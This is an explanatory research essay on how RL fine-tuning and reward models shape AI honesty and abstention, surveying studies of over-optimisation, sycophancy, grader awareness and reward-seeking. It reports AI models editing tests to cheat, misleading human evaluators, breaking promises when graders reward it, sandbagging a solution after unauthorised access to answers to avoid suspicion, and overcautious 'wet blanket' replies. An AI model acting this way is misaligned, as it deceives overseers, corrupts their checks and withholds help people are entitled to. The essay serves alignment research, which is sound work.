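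Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, examined models at successive points during fine-tuning. They found that emergent misalignment, an unwanted spread of behaviour beyond the training task, appeared late, when the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping earlier eliminated it and kept 93% of the task performance on average. With medical fine-tuning data, however, stopping early prevented a spread to untruthfulness in only 67% of cases, perhaps because bad medical advice is already close to untruthfulness.

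The three explanations lead to different predictions for the model rewarded for abstaining on questions about village history. If abstention spreads through shared features, the model should also abstain on other questions it represents as doubtful, in any language. If training gave the model a more modest character, it should also admit mistakes in its code, though it was never rewarded for doing so. If the spread depends on how far training moves the model, SFT and reinforcement learning should spread abstention about equally when both are stopped at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

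## Whether the model learns the intended disposition or what the reward model scores highly

Imagine three models that say "I'm not sure" on exactly the same training questions, including the one about the Harrowmere school, but for different reasons:

- The *honest model* hedges because it is unsure of the answer.
- The *obscurity model* hedges because questions about small villages look hard.
- The *approval model* hedges because it expects the grader to approve.

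All three earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning has no basis for favouring one over the others. Their answers differ only when something changes:

| New situation | Honest model | Obscurity model | Approval model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has learned the Harrowmere date | "1861" | "I'm not sure" | Whatever it expects the grader to favour |
| It can't recall when a famous school opened | "I'm not sure" | A confident date | Whatever it expects the grader to favour |
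| It comes to believe that graders favour firm dates | No change | No change | A confident date |

Developers want the honest model's *disposition*, a stable tendency to act in a certain way for a certain kind of reason, including in new situations. The approval model is the hardest to detect because it can behave like the honest model in any test where it predicts a careful grader. A real model may well combine all three tendencies.

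A policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes without any concept of a grader, because training strengthens whatever behaviour happens to score well. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins probably spread this way. A policy needs a concept of a grader only if it is seeking the grader's approval.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means raising a reward model's score past the point where true quality starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, and ran PPO against the smaller models, mostly without a KL penalty.

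The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α governs the early gain, and β governs how quickly the reward model's errors erode it (this β has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

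$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, true quality peaks at a gain of 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20, and the gain falls to zero by a divergence of 148. A developer who watched only the reward model's score would not notice the decline.

Part of the problem is noise. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. If training selects answers that score two points higher, true quality rises by only one point on average. Under these assumptions, true quality would keep rising, but more slowly than the score. Since it fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that something else is going on. One likely cause is that a reward model makes worse errors on answers unlike those in the comparisons it was trained on. This may be what happened to Anthropic's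 overcautious early assistant.

In these experiments, a KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence but not the true score, so its effect was much like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Using larger reward models and training them on more comparisons helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

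DPO and similar methods follow the same curve, even though they train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

More comparisons help, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain that is roughly proportional to

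$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Taken at face value, the formula means that 500 times as many comparisons raise the gain by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, again using a much larger reward model to supply the true scores. When the labels had no noise, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the diminishing returns are better established than the square root. They too trained no policies, and instead selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written.

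### Sycophancy and convincing mistakes

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. For example, a sycophantic model that would otherwise correctly date the Harrowmere school to 1861 will agree with a user who adds, "I'm fairly sure it was 1874."

A policy can learn to repeat users' answers without representing the grader at all. If users who suggest a date are right 80% of the time and the model alone is right 60% of the time, repeating the user's date earns more reward than giving the model's own answer, even when the grader checks every answer. A grader who likes agreement strengthens the habit further. The model's stated confidence then depends on the user's opinion as well as on the model's own knowledge.

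Sycophancy seems harder to remove from a reward model than a penalty on hedging. Fein and colleagues found sycophancy in recent reward models and tried the remedy that had worked for hedging, removing a single direction from the model's internal activity. This also worked for length, but not for sycophancy. They suspect that the features a reward model wrongly favours in such cases overlap with real signs of quality, so removing one direction tends to redirect the bias.

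Corrections can also overshoot. Developers of several newer reward models had curated their data to stop the models from favouring long answers, but Fein and colleagues found that these models now penalised length, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Something similar may have happened with sycophancy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The two changes could have separate causes.

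People can be misled in much the same way as reward models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. One run used a reward model trained on the votes of ordinary chatbot users, and another used one trained on evaluations of such arguments. They also trained a programming model, rewarding it when its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people tend to check code.

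Hired evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program:

| Task and reward | Change in how often evaluators approved | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, chatbot votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, evaluated arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

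Correctness barely changed in any of these runs, but the trained models became better at making wrong answers look right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training on evaluated arguments, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. For programs, the corresponding share rose by 18.3 percentage points.

The question-answering models learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent but false arguments. The programming model wrote less readable code, with fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. A classifier that had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance here. That is unsurprising if these models had simply learned whatever won approval, without intending to deceive.

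The models were small and the time limits strict, so the effect may differ in size with newer models or evaluators who have more time. But the incentive also applies to caution, because an answer that admits the passage is unclear competes for reward with one that invents a quotation to settle the matter.

### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

Developers can look for such mistakes before they train a policy. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have a language model do most of the search:

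1. It reads sampled answers with their scores and suggests features that might raise the score.
2. Another model rewrites answers with and without each feature, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, says which it prefers.
4. The search keeps features that the reward model likes and the judge dislikes, proposes variations on them, and repeats the test.

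A search for biases in a Skywork reward model found 17 candidates, 10 of which held up on new prompts. The model was based on Llama 3.1 8B and led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time.

One was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by accident. A typing error in a sampled answer led the language model to suggest spelling mistakes, which lowered the score, then repeated words, which lowered it further, and finally extra spaces, which raised it.

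Another bias, towards invented details, matters more for abstention. On questions about plausible but made-up events, adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to preferring the version with the inventions 93% of the time, but the judge preferred it only 16% of the time. Wang and colleagues speculate that rewards like this help explain why models become more convincing during RLHF.

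Fein and colleagues found that this same Skywork model penalises hedged wrong answers. A policy trained against it would therefore have two incentives to invent a date for Harrowmere, because the reward model would give "I'm not sure" a lower score and might give a higher score to an answer with a founder's name and a quotation from the parish council.

The study did not train a policy, so it can't show which biases a policy would exploit. Invented details are already common in model answers, and training could easily strengthen them. Triple spaces are so rare that a policy might never produce them during training. The search also depends on the judge. If the judge and the reward model both scored answers higher for needless hedges, the method would not count that as a bias.

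### A model taught what reward models favour

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model much like the approval model. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

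The resulting model also exploited the other five errors, and new ones that it first encountered during testing. The errors had nothing in common except that the model had learned that reward models score them highly. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this, so the model had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly.

The researchers also trained the model to conceal this motive, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Only the three teams with access to the training data succeeded. In a separate analysis, the researchers found internal features related to reward-model errors that were active while the model wrote a recipe. Switching these features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate.

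The experiment shows that such generalisation is possible, but the researchers deliberately supplied the necessary beliefs and behaviour, so they did not show that ordinary training causes it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the training combined the documents, demonstrations written under a special system prompt, and reinforcement learning. The result therefore can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

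Their replication separates the effects of the methods a little better. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the same kind of documents, then used DPO on pairs in which one answer exploited many errors and the other few. They removed every example that involved any of five errors, but DPO still made the model exploit those five more often. A copy trained by SFT on only the high-scoring answers did not generalise to those five errors.

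So preference training extended a behaviour to cases missing from its examples, while imitation did not. But both models had already been trained on text about the five errors, and DPO is not reinforcement learning. Sheshadri and colleagues mention the SFT comparison only briefly, so it is unclear how hard they tried to make SFT work.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more realistic test would start with a model that nobody had trained to please a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run. These checkpoints had no safety training, so they may behave very differently from the o3 that OpenAI released.

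The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, they give two copies of a model opposite beliefs:

1. They write a description of a fictional world in which the grader rewards one coding style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite style.
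2. A language model turns each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents describe what the authorities want but never how an AI model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
3. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each style appears.

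If R is the share of answers that use style f, G is the grader and D is the other authority, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Suppose the style appears in 70% of answers when it matches the grader's preference but not D's, and in 25% when it matches D's but not the grader's. The gap is 45 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows D's preference has a negative gap.

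The documents have to say that the two authorities disagree, because models otherwise assume that they agree. In early trials that described only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Stating the preferences in the prompt also works badly, because a model can recognise the prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 did so with one such prompt and wrote the code that users were said to want.

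The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The growth in the grader's gap was clear on some sets of tasks and small or uncertain on others.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents set a grader that rewards finishing the task against leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse:

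| Checkpoint | Promises broken, grader rewards finishing | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could keep its promises and usually did when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but its honesty depended heavily on that belief. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

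*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example that needed no fine-tuning on documents. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered "4".

The researchers checked the measure on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train two models that cheated on coding tasks by editing the tests. For one coding style, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had a weaker tendency to cheat. The documents never mentioned the cheating, so the models had learned something broader than a trick for editing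 tests.

The method gave less clear results for a model the researchers had trained to please users. On three of four sets of tasks, this model still slightly favoured the grader. They suspect the training was too weak to overcome the original model's tendency to favour the grader.

The 33-point gap in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, a released model, might mean that reward-seeking survives a full training process, or only that one authority's documents were more persuasive than another's. Changes between versions of a model are more reliable evidence than any single gap, because each version was given the same documents, but the evidence of growth during training comes from one run and mostly from short coding tasks. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, since a model may have learned the documents but failed to recall them during a task.

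### Does the reward become the model's goal?

The researcher Alex Turner objected in 2022 to the idea that reinforcement learning makes reward a model's goal. In the standard update, the reward multiplies a gradient after the answer is finished, and this changes the model's parameters. The changed parameters could implement "hedge when unsure" without representing reward. An outside observer would see a model that reliably earns high reward, but this would reflect how the model was trained more than what it aims for.

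Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can consistently earn high reward without any concept of reward, so their definition requires the model to represent its grader. Turner's account also fits much of the evidence above. Over-optimised policies, Wen and colleagues' persuasive models and the goblins all make sense as results of reward strengthening habits.

Reward can still train a capable model to predict its grader's judgements, if doing so raises its score. Suppose a grader makes mistakes on 5% of training questions, and gives 1 for the answer it marks correct and 0 for any other. A perfectly honest model averages 0.95, while a model that correctly predicts the grader's mistakes averages 1. Training would favour the second model only on that 5% of questions. With a flawless grader, the two models would score the same, so training would not remove either.

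The o3 results suggest that, in practice, a model can learn behaviour that depends on what it believes about its grader. Changing o3's beliefs about the grader moved its honesty by 78 points, which should not have happened if it had learned only habits that make no reference to a grader. Anthropic's experiment supports the narrower claim that one general tendency can replace many separate habits.

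A defender of Turner's view can still reasonably answer that a model might follow a learned rule such as "do what the people checking this work want" without caring about reward for its own sake, much as an employee can follow an auditor's checklist without wanting the auditor's praise. The grader gap can't distinguish following such a rule from caring about reward for its own sake, and its inventors don't claim that it does. Their definition also covers a model that pleases its grader to protect some other goal.

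A model that hedges because it follows a checklist and one that hedges to protect another goal would both hedge less if they came to believe that graders preferred confidence. The difference between them therefore matters less to a developer who wants honest hedging than to one who wants to predict what the model would do with no grader present. In that situation, the first model might keep hedging, but the second would have no further reason to.

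### Grader awareness in frontier models

Developers have begun to look for such reasoning in their own training runs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports a search using natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into text. The researchers translated 50 points from each transcript of a coding task and looked for "nominal" grader awareness, in which the model only registers that a grader exists, and "exploitative" grader awareness, in which it considers how its actions will look to the grader.

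The model almost never mentioned the grader in its own text, but both kinds of grader awareness became more common over training. Most of this awareness was nominal, and the increase occurred mainly in tasks where the grader was another model at high risk of being exploited.

Anthropic then tested whether the model's awareness of being graded affected its behaviour by weakening the corresponding pattern of internal activity. The model became less likely to hedge minor decisions by flagging them as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell. At least some of its hedges therefore seem to have depended on expecting to be graded.

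These hedges were a matter of presentation, and Anthropic saw no sign that grader awareness was seriously harming the model's alignment. The analysis used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released, and the autoencoders sometimes produce false readings. Grader awareness was also low in transcripts of real use inside the company. When Anthropic edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits declined much more clearly than grader awareness did, so other cues must have contributed.

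A refusal in the same system card is harder to interpret. Someone had started Mythos 5's answer with text from a fictitious "breach manual". The model continued the text briefly, then declined to go on. Its answer did not mention a test, but the translated activity included "My best guess is you're testing whether I'll comply." Anthropic could not tell whether this suspicion contributed to the refusal, which either an honest model or an approval model could have produced.

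One way to investigate whether a model has learned the intended disposition is to weaken internal patterns linked to suspecting a test. When Anthropic weakened one such pattern in Mythos 5, the model mentioned its suspicions less and behaved worse in simulated scenarios, including by cooperating more with misuse, though it still rarely helped with weapons of mass destruction. But weakening some unrelated patterns changed its behaviour about as much, so this is only weak evidence that the model behaves well because it expects a test.

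Højmark and colleagues collected similar findings about other models. A monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

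### Tests for refusals, caveats and confidence

The grader gap can be measured for refusals with little modification. Researchers could give one copy of a model documents stating that graders reward refusing questions about drug interactions while the developer wants careful answers, and give another copy documents stating the reverse. A positive gap would indicate that the model seeks the graders' approval, and a negative gap would indicate that it defers to the developer. A gap near zero could mean that the model judges the danger for itself, as long as it can recall the documents when asked.

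The test should also include clearly dangerous requests, because a model that handles borderline questions differently after learning of a new policy may be doing what its developer wants. But if it helps someone build a bomb because it believes graders reward compliance, its earlier refusals did not reflect a stable disposition to avoid harm.

The best starting point for studying caveats is probably Anthropic's experiment on weakening grader awareness, which measured how often the model hedged but not whether the lost hedges had been informative. Adding the earlier measure G, the error rate of hedged answers minus that of unhedged ones, would show this. Suppose a model hedges 100 of 200 answers, and 40 of the hedged answers and 20 of the others are wrong, so G is 20 percentage points. Weakening grader awareness then removes 50 hedges from answers of which only 10 were wrong. Of the 50 answers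 still hedged, 30 are wrong, compared with 30 of the 150 unhedged ones, so G rises to 40 points and the lost hedges would have been mostly uninformative. If G fell instead, expecting a grader would have been helping to produce useful hedges, which the model might stop giving in ordinary use.

The developer could measure how much more the model warns about risk on dangerous questions than on harmless ones, then check whether that difference stays the same when nothing suggests its answers will be graded.

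Stated confidence allows the most complete test, because developers can change what a model knows as well as what it believes about graders. They could fine-tune separate copies on three sets of documents:

- *The date.* These documents mention that the Harrowmere school opened in 1861.
- *The village.* These describe Harrowmere at the same length but never give the date.
- *The grader.* These claim that graders reward high confidence, while users want honest estimates.

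The honest model's confidence should rise only after it reads about the date. The obscurity model should also become more confident after reading about the village, because Harrowmere no longer looks obscure. Without the village documents, a developer could easily mistake the obscurity model for the honest model. The approval model's confidence should rise after it reads about the grader, even though it has learned nothing new about the school.

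A real model might respond to all three sets, and the size of each response would indicate how much each tendency contributes. These results would hold only for similar questions. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to vary with context, so a model could be honest about village schools in a chat and still seek approval when it reports on its own code.
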